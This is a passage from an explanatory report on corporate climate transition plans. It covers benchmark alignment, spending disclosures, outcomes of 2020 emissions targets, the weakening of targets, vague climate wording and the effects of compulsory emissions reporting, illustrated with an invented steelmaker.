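TPI Centre applied the method to 554 large companies in 12 high-emitting sectors for its 2025 report. Their combined planned emissions between 2020 and 2050 would exceed their 1.5°C intensity budget by 61% and their 2°C budget by 13%.

Long-term targets have improved considerably. According to LSE, the share of companies aligned with 1.5°C in 2050 rose from 9% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, and the share aligned with neither 1.5°C nor "below 2°C" fell from 82% to 56%. Around three-quarters of companies were aligned with neither for 2027–28, and the same was true for 2035. Sustainable Investor, a trade publication, reported somewhat better near-term alignment, with around a third of companies tracking the 1.5°C benchmark in 2027–28. By both accounts, most companies' near-term targets were too weak. Emissions accumulate while companies delay cuts, which is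 why the overshoot can be so large even though so many companies promise to reach net zero.

Industries varied widely in how far they were from their benchmarks, with aluminium, oil and gas, and coal mining the furthest away. TPI Centre's *Latest Carbon Performance data for aluminium now available* (2026) reports that aluminium's overshoot is 176% of its 1.5°C budget and 97% of its 2°C budget. Shipping was the only sector to come in under its 1.5°C budget, because two large firms had relatively ambitious targets.

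Between 2020 and 2023, the average carmaker or electricity company cut its emissions intensity nearly five times as fast as the average cement or steel company. Carmakers can sell electric vehicles and power companies can build wind and solar farms, all of which already work commercially. Many other companies rely on unproven technologies. TPI's 2050 score is the same for a power company that will replace coal with solar panels and a steelmaker that is counting on cheap hydrogen, if both have promised the same level of alignment.

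The 61% could be wrong in either direction. The calculation assumes that companies meet their targets, but Russell, who chairs TPI, saw a disconnect between the targets companies set and the reductions they report. To align with the Paris Agreement, companies would have to cut emissions far faster than they have in recent years. This suggests that the true overshoot will be larger. However, emissions may still fall at companies with weak targets or none, for example because their electricity suppliers become cleaner.

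The 1.5°C benchmark also becomes harder to meet each year that the world emits too much, because less of the carbon budget remains. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the United Nations Environment Programme now considers a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable". A company can carry out its plan exactly and still fall out of alignment because other companies and governments did too little. Amin gives this as one reason why carmakers and electricity companies still miss the benchmark despite their progress. Missing the 1.5°C benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of a company's bad faith than it was ten years ago, though exceeding the 2°C budget is harder to excuse.

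The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks large companies on their contribution to public goals, reached a similar conclusion about a smaller group. Its *Advancing corporate transition planning to enable a fossil free future* (2026) covers 280 companies in oil and gas, electricity, steel and cars, and judges both their ambition and their credibility inadequate. Its earlier report, *Transition Planning As Core Economic Strategy* (2025), gives some reason to take ambitious targets seriously. Using emissions data from 2019 to 2024, it found that companies with more ambitious targets were more likely to cut emissions in line with a 1.5°C budget. The targets may have led these companies to cut more, or companies that already expected to cut their emissions may have found ambitious targets easy to set.

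### Following the money

Companies can announce targets for free, so spending on equipment such as a hydrogen furnace, which costs billions, ought to be a good test of whether they mean what they say. But few companies disclose enough to apply this test. Only 25% of the companies the World Benchmarking Alliance assessed disclosed how much they invest in low-carbon projects, and CDP found disclosure on financial planning in 17% of cases.

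Even a company that publishes its green spending may leave out investments that work against its emissions targets. Suppose Marlow spends its €3 billion on the hydrogen plant and also spends €400 million in 2030 relining its other blast furnace, which will then burn coal until 2045. Its green spending is €3 billion whether or not it relines the old furnace. To disclose capital expenditure alignment, meaning that its investment spending as a whole is consistent with its emissions targets, Marlow would have to account for the €400 million as well.

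Klein, Polzin and Urbach (2026), in *Planning to fail?*, tested whether companies that make these disclosures have better targets. They used TPI's Carbon Performance assessments of large listed companies in industries where emissions are hard to cut, and scored each company from 0 (aligned with no benchmark) to 3 (aligned with 1.5°C). The scores for 2027/28 cover 411 companies, and those for later years cover slightly more.

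The share of companies projected to be aligned with 1.5°C is 31% in 2027/28, 23% in 2035 and 38% in 2050. Between 2027/28 and 2050, the share rises from 23% to 65% for cement companies and from 28% to 61% for steelmakers. For oil and gas companies, it rises from 4% to only 12%, or about seven of the 59 oil and gas companies.

Klein and colleagues interpret the dip in 2035 as a loss of ambition in the years when companies need to make their deepest changes. A company can drop out of alignment without planning to raise its emissions. The 1.5°C benchmark for steel falls by more than 60% between 2030 and 2040, so a steelmaker that keeps cutting at a modest pace will miss it. But the dip does show that many companies have left the hardest work until after 2035.

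The financial analysis covered the 369 companies with complete data. It used a regression to estimate how each factor was related to alignment, holding constant sector, region, company size and a rating of emissions performance. Companies that disclosed capital expenditure alignment were 32.3 percentage points more likely to have a 2050 target in line with 1.5°C. The difference was 8 points for companies that disclosed green spending in general, which is too small to distinguish from chance. It was 21.1 points for companies with plans to phase out spending on carbon-intensive assets, which also fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

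These results fit the story of Marlow's two furnaces, but the 32.3-point figure is fragile. Only about 0.5% of the roughly 2,000 companies in the TPI data, or about ten, disclosed capital expenditure alignment. Even if all ten were in the regression, they would make up less than 3% of its sample. A few companies with different targets could have changed the result substantially.

Companies that disclosed alignment had about 90% lower odds of being in a higher category in 2027/28 and 2035, and higher odds only in 2050. Klein and colleagues suggest that these companies may be early adopters that are struggling, or may be open about their current misalignment. They also acknowledge that the near-term estimates are less reliable because few companies make this disclosure. The 2050 estimate has the same problem. Klein and colleagues also misread an odds ratio of 9.56 when they say that disclosing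 companies are "nearly 10 times more likely" to achieve alignment, since a probability of 38% cannot grow tenfold.

More fundamentally, the study measures the alignment of targets, which are promises about future emissions, and the spending disclosures are also companies' own statements. It therefore shows that companies that say one encouraging thing about the future tend to say another. The researchers also note that they studied associations at a single point in time and could not establish causation. A board that takes climate change seriously might well adopt both a strong target and a spending rule without either having led to the other.

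### Does cheaper finance go with better targets?

The summary of *Planning to fail?* links lower financing costs to more credible strategies, but the paper's detailed results are mixed. Klein and colleagues measured what each company pays, on average, to raise money from lenders and shareholders. In the raw data, companies with higher costs had slightly worse 2050 targets (a correlation of −0.15). But when the regression held sector, region and the other factors constant, an increase of one standard deviation in financing costs went with 48% higher odds of better alignment.

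An invented example with four companies shows how both can be true.

| Company | Cost of finance | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Power company A | 5% | 2.0 |
| Power company B | 6% | 2.4 |
| Oil company C | 9% | 0.3 |
| Oil company D | 10% | 0.7 |

Across all four, higher financing costs go with worse targets, because oil companies have both. Within each industry, though, the company with higher financing costs has the better target.

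Klein and colleagues think high financing costs may make oil exploration, which takes many years to pay back, less attractive than renewable energy. That is possible, but renewable projects also need a lot of money upfront, which is why Rose and colleagues' work on dependencies treats the cost of capital as an obstacle to them. When Klein and colleagues used the cost of long-term debt instead, more expensive borrowing was associated with worse alignment. An investor therefore can't safely conclude that cheaper finance leads companies to set better targets, or that better targets earn them cheaper finance.

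The study's company examples are more useful. The Swiss cement company Holcim has committed more than 4 billion Swiss francs to its decarbonisation strategy through 2032, and discloses the alignment of its spending over five to ten years. Enel plans to stop generating power from coal by 2027 and from all fossil fuels by 2040, but its published spending plans end in 2027. The Australian steelmaker BlueScope gives investment figures for each plant but doesn't make clear when it will stop spending on carbon-intensive equipment. All three are among the better companies in their industries.

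Companies rarely budget beyond one business cycle, and European reporting standards do not require them to disclose spending more than ten years ahead, but TPI assesses their plans to 2050. Klein and colleagues argue that standard-setters should ask for detail over the planning horizon that companies use. Shorter-term disclosures can still show decisions that affect emissions decades later. Marlow cannot sensibly budget for 2045, for example, but it will decide by 2030 whether to reline a furnace that would still be burning coal in 2045. Disclosing its spending plans for the next five years would reveal that decision.

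### When the emissions figures themselves are flexible

All these comparisons start from emissions that companies report, and companies have some choice in how to count them. According to *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026), a press release from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, accounting flexibility alone can change a company's reported emissions by roughly a factor of two, so the same company could look like a leader or a laggard.

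Marlow has little choice over the 9 million tonnes it reports from its own sites, because it knows how much coal it buys. For the electricity it buys, it could report 1 million tonnes, based on the average power station on its grid, or close to zero once it has contracts with wind farms. Its Scope 3 figure of 3 million tonnes depends on which suppliers and activities it includes and on the emission rates it assumes for them. A factor of two is therefore more plausible for a food company or a retailer, whose emissions come mostly from suppliers, than for a steelmaker.

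If a company's true intensity is 1.6 but its chosen method gives 0.8, it will appear to beat a benchmark of 0.99 that it badly misses. Switching methods partway through a plan is worse, because the company could then report that it had halved its emissions without changing its operations. An assessor can limit the problem by specifying which processes count, as Dietz and colleagues do when they exclude hot rolling from the steel benchmark, and by requiring companies to recalculate earlier years whenever they change method.

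In the IIASA release, researchers led by Ramana Gudipudi of the business school ESMT Berlin propose a "blueprint" for each industry, with common rules for counting emissions, setting targets, tracking progress and dealing with the emissions that remain. For food and drink companies, it would cover farming, packaging, transport and refrigeration, and would identify emissions that are very hard to avoid, such as methane from livestock. Such rules would make targets easier to compare, but would also give companies a reason to lobby for a generous definition of hard-to-avoid emissions.

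### The companies' reply

Companies that do badly on these tests often answer that they cannot carry out a transition alone. Marlow needs someone to make the hydrogen, someone to build the pipeline and customers who will pay more for clean steel. Rose and colleagues reviewed research on what holds back low-carbon technologies and interviewed people who work on transition plans. The dependencies they identified include national policy, the cost of capital, public acceptance, infrastructure, raw materials and skilled workers.

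In one illustration, a power company aims to cut its direct emissions by 70% by 2035. Half of that reduction is to come from closing two coal plants in 2035 instead of 2040, but the company has already promised the government to keep them running until 2040. A checklist would show a dated target and a named action, but not that half the reduction depends on the government releasing the company from that promise. Even if the plants close in 2040, the emissions from the five extra years cannot be undone.

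The evidence on industries supports this reply. Carmakers and power companies have cut their emissions intensity much faster than steelmakers, and differences in how much their managers care are unlikely to explain the gap. Amin observes that companies that reduce their emissions effectively tend to operate under strong public policy, such as carbon pricing or targets for cleaner electricity. He also credits Britain's Contracts for Difference, which guaranteed renewable generators a stable price when their electricity was still expensive. He suggests that without such policies, a company may hold back capital spending because it doubts that it will remain competitive.

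Everyone Rose and colleagues interviewed agreed that companies have some control over the outside factors their plans depend on, and a responsibility to manage them. Companies can sign long-term contracts with suppliers, lobby for helpful policies, share the cost of infrastructure with competitors and prepare a backup plan. One property finance company found that its clients were not installing heat pumps, so it created financial products to encourage installation and formed partnerships with heat pump providers. This had a limited effect, and the company's interviewee thought policy mattered more.

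The scope of an emission doesn't reliably show how much control a company has over it. One interviewee said their company had more influence over emissions from the use of its products than over those from its own mining equipment, for which clean technology and infrastructure were lacking. This weakens the argument that oil companies should answer only for their own operations. Although they cannot force drivers to buy electric cars, they decide how much to invest in finding more oil.

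Most methods for assessing plans barely consider outside factors that could affect whether a plan succeeds. Only one of the 64 indicators that Colesanti Senni and colleagues collected concerns such a factor. TPI's rules for oil and gas can even discourage companies from disclosing that they depend on customers. Klein and colleagues explain that TPI will not assess a target if the company says that meeting it depends on customers but does not specify what they must do. A company that depends on customers just as much but never mentions them is assessed, and may count as aligned.

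Companies may also play down their dependencies to reassure investors that the plan will work, or exaggerate them to avoid having to act. Rose and colleagues propose a risk figure that would help to expose both distortions, but most interviewees doubted that anyone could calculate the probabilities it needs. The researchers therefore recommend starting with the size of the reduction at stake, which is much easier to estimate, and adding a rough judgement of how likely the problem is.

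Detail is probably the best way to tell a real constraint from an excuse. A statement that Marlow "needs supportive policies" is useless to an investor. Marlow could instead say that it needs 140,000 tonnes of clean hydrogen a year from 2032 at no more than €4 a kilogram, that it has contracts for a third of this, and that it will convert the furnace to natural gas if the rest is not available (these figures are invented). An outsider could then check in 2032 whether the hydrogen was unavailable and, if so, whether Marlow had converted the furnace.

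In 2025, ArcelorMittal cancelled plans to convert two German steel plants to cleaner production, even though €1.3 billion in state subsidies was on offer, according to Kampmann. The subsidies may have been too small to make up for expensive energy or for customers unwilling to pay more. If a steelmaker states in advance the energy price and level of demand at which a conversion makes sense, investors can check such an explanation against actual prices and demand.

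## Whether companies meet their targets, and what happens when they do not

Marlow Steel has promised to halve its emissions by 2035. It may meet that target, miss it, weaken it beforehand by choosing a later date or a smaller cut, or stop mentioning it. Someone who reads only Marlow's 2035 report could easily overlook the last two possibilities, so researchers have to follow each target from year to year. The best evidence comes from targets that ended in 2020, the first year in which many corporate climate targets fell due.

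### What became of the 2020 targets

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracks 1,041 companies that had reported to CDP an emissions target ending in 2020. These companies directly emitted a combined 2.5 billion tonnes that year, about 5% of the world's total. The study includes only targets that covered more than 80% of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions and ran for more than three years. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

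CDP asks companies every year what targets they have and how far they have got. The researchers found each company's last report on its 2020 target and sorted the companies by what that report contained.

| Outcome | The company's last report on its target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Gave progress of 100% or the status "achieved" | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed | Came in 2021, with the target still unmet | 88 | 8.5% |
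| Disappeared | Came before 2021, with the target still unmet | 320 | 30.7% |

The sample excludes companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether, so the 320 in the last row kept answering the questionnaire but left this target out. Similarly, Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's 2020 target was missing from the airline's financial statements when that year arrived. By then, Finnair had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

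Some of the 320 companies probably dropped a target they expected to miss, while others replaced it with a more ambitious one. For targets on total emissions, the researchers could work out the result from emissions the companies still disclosed, and 63% of these companies would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320, there would be about 202 unreported misses on top of the 88 reported ones. Most companies would still have met their targets, but the failure rate would be about 28%, more than three times the reported rate, and about 70% of failures would have gone unreported. The pandemic does not explain the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

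The classification favors companies in one respect, because a company with several targets counts as successful if it met one and missed none, even if it silently dropped another. Companies also report their own results. Jiang and colleagues checked apparent failures against the companies' sustainability reports to remove mistakes, but tested the claims of success only as a group.

Companies met their targets less often in industries where emissions are hard to cut. About 71% of health care companies met theirs, compared with 51% in materials, a sector that includes steel and cement. Only two of the 28 energy companies reported missing their targets, but the targets of 11 others disappeared.

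In countries with compulsory environmental disclosure, 57% of companies met their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere, mainly because more targets disappeared in the countries with compulsory disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under closer scrutiny may prefer to drop a target than to miss it publicly. Alternatively, companies elsewhere may be less strict about what they report as a success.

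### What a missed target cost

Few of the 88 companies that missed their targets drew attention to the failure. Of the 78 whose sustainability reports the researchers found, 26 acknowledged the miss, 16 of them in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Readers of the other 10 reports had to compare the target with the result themselves. Twelve companies in the whole sample issued a press release about the outcome of their target, and all 12 had met it.

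Journalists covered 48 of the targets that companies met, three of those they missed and none of those that disappeared. The researchers searched headlines for keywords, so they may have overlooked articles that mentioned a missed target further down.

They then looked for penalties, starting with the stock market. They compared each company's share price with what the market's overall movement would have predicted, over three days around each of these events: CDP releasing the results to investors, companies that had missed their targets publishing their sustainability reports, and the media covering an outcome. Missing a target had no significant effect on share prices or trading volume.

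To detect slower reactions, they compared changes at companies that missed their targets with changes at companies that met them. Suppose the average environmental rating fell from 60 to 58 among companies that missed and from 65 to 63 among those that succeeded (invented figures). Both groups lost two points, so the comparison would show no penalty for missing. They found no significant penalty in environmental ratings from two agencies, the tone of media coverage or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders of US companies.

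Companies' environmental ratings and longer-term media sentiment had both improved after they announced the same targets years earlier. Companies could therefore benefit from announcing a target without facing any measurable penalty for missing it.

Jiang and colleagues also considered more benign explanations for the lack of penalties. Investors might have reacted earlier, when a company first fell behind, or excused a miss because the target was ambitious or because of the pandemic. Emissions might also matter little in some industries. None of these accounted for the lack of penalties, although MSCI, one of the rating agencies, gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

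With only 88 failures, the tests could still have missed a small penalty. The data on ratings and shareholder proposals also end in 2021, only a few months after the results came out, so they would not capture shareholders' responses at the next annual meeting.

Two of the companies whose failures made the news seemed to suffer. Over the 12 days around the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did almost 6% worse than market movements would predict, and FedEx's about 4% worse. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Other news could have moved either share price, so these two cases are weak evidence. Both companies had admitted missing their targets in their own reports, and the researchers worry that the public punishes companies that are honest about failing more than those that hide it.

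Shareholders may not even regard a miss as bad news. A later study, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), found that share prices tended to fall when companies announced emissions targets. It covered 2,417 announcements, whereas the earlier study could test the share prices of only 90 companies and found no significant effect. Prices fell further when a company's disclosures were more credible, and companies with larger falls went on to cut their emissions more. Investors apparently recognised the serious promises and expected them to be expensive to keep. If so, they would have little reason to sell when a company broke one.

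### Weakening a target before the deadline

A company that expects to miss a target can change it years before the deadline. In November 2026, Net Zero Tracker published an analysis of changes to targets at the world's 50 largest listed companies. It looked for improvements as well as weaker milestones, narrower coverage of emissions and commitments reworded as aspirations. More companies were weakening or dropping targets than strengthening them. Most of the negative changes had happened since 2024, particularly at financial institutions and oil and gas companies.

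The tracker also reported that 92% of the 4,062 governments and companies it follows had kept the same or a similar target status since 2025. Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026) quotes the tracker's conclusion that there was "little evidence of widespread abandonment". The share of US companies with a net zero target fell only from 52% to 51%, despite growing political hostility, and the share in China rose from 23% to 28%.

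These figures are good evidence that few companies have given up on net zero altogether, but weaker evidence that their targets are as strict as before, because a company can weaken its interim target and keep the same status. Suppose Marlow changes its 2035 target from a 50% cut to a 30% cut but still promises net zero by 2050. If its emissions fall in a straight line to each target, its total net emissions from 2025 to 2050 rise from 112.5 million tonnes to 137.5 million, a 22% increase. The 92% figure also covers countries and cities, and presumably includes organisations that had no target in either year.

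Smaller companies may be maintaining their climate ambition better than the largest 50. DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* cites an analysis by the consultancy PwC of more than 4,000 companies that report to CDP, in which 37% had raised their ambition and 16% had scaled it back. However, companies that choose to keep reporting to CDP are probably more committed than average.

Some retreats also make companies more honest. Eco-Business' *Companies are not ditching net zero*, an opinion article, argues that many companies are rightly withdrawing claims of carbon neutrality that they could never substantiate. Dropping such a claim does not weaken a company's plan. But the article also lists changes that do affect future emissions, such as BP abandoning its target of cutting oil and gas output by 2030, and Volvo and Air New Zealand weakening their near-term ambitions.

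Banks have retreated from their climate commitments more clearly than most companies. A bank's own offices emit little, so its important climate targets cover the emissions of the companies it lends to, usually one industry at a time. TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026) examined 36 large banks and found that they had reduced their overall ambition over the past three years. Some had cancelled commitments, targets and policies. Banks set the most industry targets in 2022 and 2023 and far fewer afterwards, and none of the banks that TPI had assessed over the past three years set a new 2030 target in 2026.

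That last finding is less bad than it sounds, because most of the banks already had targets for cars, electricity, oil and gas, and steel, and by 2026 a 2030 target left only four years to act. But few banks had targets for chemicals, food or the coal used in steelmaking, so they still had industries to cover. The shortage of time also doesn't explain why some banks cancelled targets they already had.

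The retreat also ended the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a voluntary group whose members had committed to bring their lending into line with net zero by 2050. The members first loosened the rules, shifting the group's focus from setting targets to helping banks carry them out. The Daily Climate's *Banks revise climate goals as shift toward net-zero stalls globally* reports that more than 80% of members voted and 90% of those supported the change. The members still voted to close the alliance in October 2025. Argus Media, a news service covering energy markets, reported that an equivalent group for asset managers relaunched with weaker targets and that the British bank NatWest had removed some of its prohibitions on financing oil and gas producers.

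A sustainability executive at First Abu Dhabi Bank defended the alliance's rule change by saying that banks' view of what was achievable had changed greatly since 2021. That is a fair point about any one bank, since meeting its targets depends on what its borrowers do. It explains less well why so many large banks and oil companies changed course at about the same time, when politicians in the US were turning against climate commitments.

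### Does vague wording predict rising emissions?

Readers could spot trouble years before the deadline if companies that do not mean to keep their promises write about them differently. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*. By "cheap talk" they mean climate commitments too vague to check. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, on about two million paragraphs about climate from news, research abstracts and company reports, then used it to find the commitments in 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 and classify them as specific or vague.

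Each report's score is the share of its climate commitments that are vague, such as a promise to "play our part in a greener future", rather than specific, such as a promise to close a particular furnace in 2032. If Marlow's annual report contains 20 paragraphs with a climate commitment, and 12 of them give no checkable detail, its score is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6.

Bingler and colleagues found no significant relationship between the vagueness of companies' climate commitments and their emissions growth over the whole period from 2010 to 2020. From 2017 to 2020, however, companies with vaguer commitments increased their total emissions faster. The link was weaker for Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and statistically significant in only one of two versions of the test. The clearest result is therefore for total emissions, which are the least reliable figures because they include Scope 3 emissions, which companies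 and data providers often have to estimate. Vague commitments are a warning sign in the recent data, but an investor could not use them to predict what a particular company will do.

The study is more informative about which companies make specific promises. Companies that investors were pressing through Climate Action 100+ had cheap talk scores about four to six percentage points lower than comparable companies. Companies that publicly supported the voluntary reporting recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures scored slightly higher. A company can easily sign up to a general standard, but a vague answer is less likely to satisfy an investor who asks about a particular furnace.

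*Discourse vs emissions* (Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq, 2025) applied the same language models to recent reports from 828 US-listed companies. Larger and higher-emitting companies made slightly more commitments and described more specific actions than others, although the researchers had expected heavy emitters to be vaguer. These commitments and actions were not consistently accompanied by numerical targets. Writing styles were so similar across companies that the researchers suspected widespread imitation, which would make the text a poor guide to which companies are serious.

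The paper's data cover a single point in time, so they cannot be used to test whether wording predicts later emissions. The paper also describes a labelling rule that seems reversed, in which a report that mostly mentions net zero gets the label for ordinary reduction targets, and one that mostly mentions ordinary reduction targets gets the net zero label. The error may be only in the text, but the results on numerical targets need caution until someone has checked.

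What managers say aloud to investors seems to be a better guide to whether a company will cut its emissions. *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2022, later revised) studies the calls in which managers discuss results with investors. The revised version, which uses data from 4,921 companies between 2002 and 2024, estimates how much each company would be expected to talk about climate, given its characteristics. Companies whose managers talked about it more than expected tended to cut their carbon dioxide emissions later.

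The link was strongest for unscripted answers to questions, and for industries that already had workable ways to cut emissions. In energy and other industries where emissions are hard to cut, the cuts came only over longer periods, which the researchers interpret as slow progress more than greenwashing. A communications department or a language model can polish an annual report, but a manager who can explain without preparation how a hydrogen plant is progressing has probably been working on it.

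### Why ambitious companies cut more

The best reason to take targets seriously is that the World Benchmarking Alliance's 2025 report on 1,260 companies found a link between ambitious targets and actual emissions cuts. Most companies aiming to cut their Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 60% or more had stayed within the 1.5°C pathway for their industry.

The alliance concluded that ambitious targets drive real cuts in emissions, even without a detailed plan. Few of the ambitious companies had such a plan. Only 40% described relevant measures, 12% also estimated how much those measures would cut emissions, and 2.6% also gave the investment needed. If the alliance is right, assessors who count disclosures are measuring something less important than the target.

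Another possible explanation is that companies set more ambitious targets when they already expect their emissions to fall. For example, a power company that will soon have to close its old coal plants can safely promise a 60% cut, while one that has just built coal plants might promise 10%. The first will cut more even if neither target affects any decision. Some companies may also have set their targets partway through the period, after seeing their emissions fall. Comparing companies within an industry does not remove either problem.

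*2021–2024 in review*, an earlier work from the alliance by Dang, Gonzalez and colleagues, has a related weakness. It divided 450 companies in high-emitting industries into leaders, followers and laggards, and examined what raised a company's odds of being in a better group. Of the five significant factors, having a robust transition plan ranked first, at 36.7%, and consistently cutting Scope 1 and 2 emissions ranked last, at 9.8%. But the study defined leaders partly by their transition plans, so the result for transition plans is close to circular.

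The 2020 results also look better than they would for a typical group of companies. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with 2020 targets were more valuable and had better environmental records than other companies reporting to CDP. Companies that set targets later tended to have worse records. The success rate for 2030 targets, which many more companies have set, could well be lower.

Many of the 2020 targets may also have been easy. An average cut of 24% is small compared with the 50% cut that Marlow has promised, and a company gets part of the way without doing anything if its electricity comes from a grid with fewer coal plants each year. Some targets were for emissions intensity, so a growing company could meet them while its total emissions rose. But within the sample, companies with harder targets were no more likely to miss them, so the difficulty of the targets does not explain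 which companies failed.

It does help explain how most companies could meet their 2020 targets while the World Benchmarking Alliance finds 82% of companies above their 1.5°C pathway. The alliance estimates that companies above their pathway have together emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes more than it allowed since 2019, while companies below theirs have emitted roughly 1 billion tonnes less.

Companies can also meet a target by selling the assets that produce their emissions. If Marlow sold one of its two furnaces to a rival, its emissions would fall from 10 million tonnes to 5.5 million, which is nearly all of the cut it promised, but the furnace would still burn the same amount of coal. The usual remedy is to recalculate the starting figure as if Marlow had never owned the furnace, so that the sale doesn't count towards the target.

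The World Benchmarking Alliance guards against this by using only companies whose figures cover the same operations every year. Only 52% of companies met this condition for Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and those that had bought or sold large businesses were presumably more likely to be excluded. Jiang and colleagues instead checked the causes that companies gave CDP for changes in their emissions. Companies that met their targets reported larger cuts from measures such as energy efficiency and renewable power than companies that missed them. Selling businesses therefore can't alone explain the successes, though these breakdowns are also self-reported.

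### Why misses go unpunished

Climate targets lack most of the reporting rules and consequences that apply to profit forecasts. Companies publish their financial results on a date that investors know in advance, under accounting rules that limit how far they can dispute the results. Research that Jiang and colleagues cite links missed profit targets to falling share prices, smaller bonuses and the departure of chief executives.

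The long horizon is part of the reason. The chief executive who announced Marlow's target in 2025 will probably have retired by 2035, and almost certainly by 2050. A successor can blame them for an unrealistic promise and set a new target. Tying pay to the target, as Marlow does, helps only if the bonus depends on emissions. In their study of announcements, Jiang and colleagues found that pay linked to environmental and social goals gave managers an incentive to announce targets, which they can do long before anyone knows whether the targets will be met.

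A company can also dispute whether it missed its target. Suppose Marlow emits 6 million tonnes in 2035. Measured against the 10 million tonnes it emitted in 2025, it has cut 40% and missed its target. If it switches its baseline to an earlier, busier year in which it emitted 12 million tonnes (an invented figure), it has cut 50% and can announce a success. Companies often have good reasons to revise a baseline, such as a merger or a corrected measurement. Progress on Scope 3 emissions is even harder to judge. The NewClimate Institute, a research organisation, points out that a company's Scope 3 figures may not be comparable between years because its business model and market share keep changing.

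Most importantly, nobody has the job of checking whether companies meet their targets. The Science Based Targets initiative, a voluntary body, approves many companies' targets when they set them, and raters and journalists give credit at the same stage. In an opinion article, the NewClimate Institute argues that this system rewards ambition over action, with little scrutiny of whether companies deliver. Investors received the data on the 2020 targets in October 2021, but Jiang and colleagues did not publish their count of the outcomes until January 2025. Campaigners sometimes take individual companies to court, but these cases do not replace checking every company that sets a target.

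Some evidence suggests that scrutiny would help companies keep to their targets. Targets were less likely to fail or disappear in countries with a freer press, and companies whose emissions received more media coverage met their targets more often. These countries and companies differ from others in many ways, so scrutiny may not be the cause. Net Zero Tracker plans to launch a tool in early 2027 that will make changes to corporate targets easier to follow, which should at least make it harder for companies to drop targets without saying so.

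Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies could announce the results of their emissions targets on a fixed date, as they do with profits. Marlow would then have to publish its 2035 result on a known day in 2036, whoever was running the company by then. Journalists would know when to look for the result without a press release, and could report it if the company failed to publish one.

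## What changes when climate reporting is compulsory

Most of the plans assessors have scored were voluntary, and a company with nothing good to report could choose not to publish one. The scores therefore don't directly show what happens when a law removes that choice. Heavy emitters might cut their emissions because the figures are public, or they might only publish more documents.

The effect of compulsory climate reporting depends largely on what companies must publish. Researchers have found that emissions fell after governments made companies or factories report them. Laws that require transition plans have a shorter and weaker record.

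### Reporting emissions, disclosing a plan and adopting one

| Duty | What Marlow Steel would have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report emissions | Publish its tonnes of greenhouse gases every year | UK regulations of 2013 |
| Disclose a plan if it has one | Publish its plan, or say that it has none | EU Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) |
| Adopt a plan | Write a plan, whether or not the board wants one | EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), before its amendment |

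A company that only has to report its emissions can go on emitting as much as before. The CSRD requires more, but it doesn't oblige any company to have a plan. Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, quotes the relevant reporting standard in *A transition plan barometer for banks* (2025). The standard requires a company without a plan to say whether it will adopt one and, if so, when. Marlow could comply by stating that it has no plan and does not intend to adopt one.

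### Do companies cut emissions when they have to report them?

Since 2013, UK companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their Scope 1 and 2 emissions and a measure of emissions intensity in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies in other EU countries between 2009 and 2018.

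They used a method called difference-in-differences. If emissions fall from 100 to 85 at companies covered by a new law, and from 100 to 93 at similar companies not covered by it, the estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two falls, 15 − 7 = 8. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

Downar and colleagues estimated that the UK rule cut companies' direct emissions by about 8%. Emissions also fell by roughly 10% relative to sales and 13% relative to production costs, so the companies were not just producing less. Their gross margins did not change significantly.

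The emissions data are unusually good because large industrial sites in the EU's carbon market already had to report verified emissions. The researchers therefore had consistent figures from before and after the rule and did not depend on what companies chose to publish. They excluded sites that had closed. They also excluded power stations, because the UK had raised the carbon price for electricity producers in the same year.

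The result is surprising, because anyone could already look up each site's emissions in a public register, and more than two-thirds of the UK companies took part in CDP. The rule made companies add up their sites' emissions and publish the total in a report that the board has to approve. Downar and colleagues compare this to a pillory, because customers, employees and investors can see how much a company emits.

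The rule covered only companies incorporated in the UK, so the estimate may include the effects of anything else that happened to UK companies after 2013. The same regulations introduced other environmental reporting duties, and the register would not show emissions that companies had moved outside Europe.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. In an earlier version of the paper, Downar and colleagues (2020) estimated a fall of 14% to 18%, about twice the published figure. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, studied the same law and found a fall of about 16%, but used CDP data and commercial estimates of emissions, which are less reliable than verified figures. Both studies found a fall, and the estimate based on the best data is the smallest.

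Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found almost the same number for a different kind of rule. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program required more than 6,200 industrial facilities, which produced about half of US emissions, to measure their greenhouse gases from 2010. Many had to give figures for individual boilers and furnaces. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first published the data in January 2012. Over the next two years, emissions at US facilities, again excluding power stations, fell by 7.9% relative to facilities in Canada, where large emitters had been reporting since 2004.

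This study is especially useful because facilities measured their emissions and reported them privately to the EPA before the figures were published. They did not significantly reduce their emissions when private reporting began, but they did once the figures were public. The first finding is less certain, because Tomar had to estimate what the facilities had emitted before 2010.

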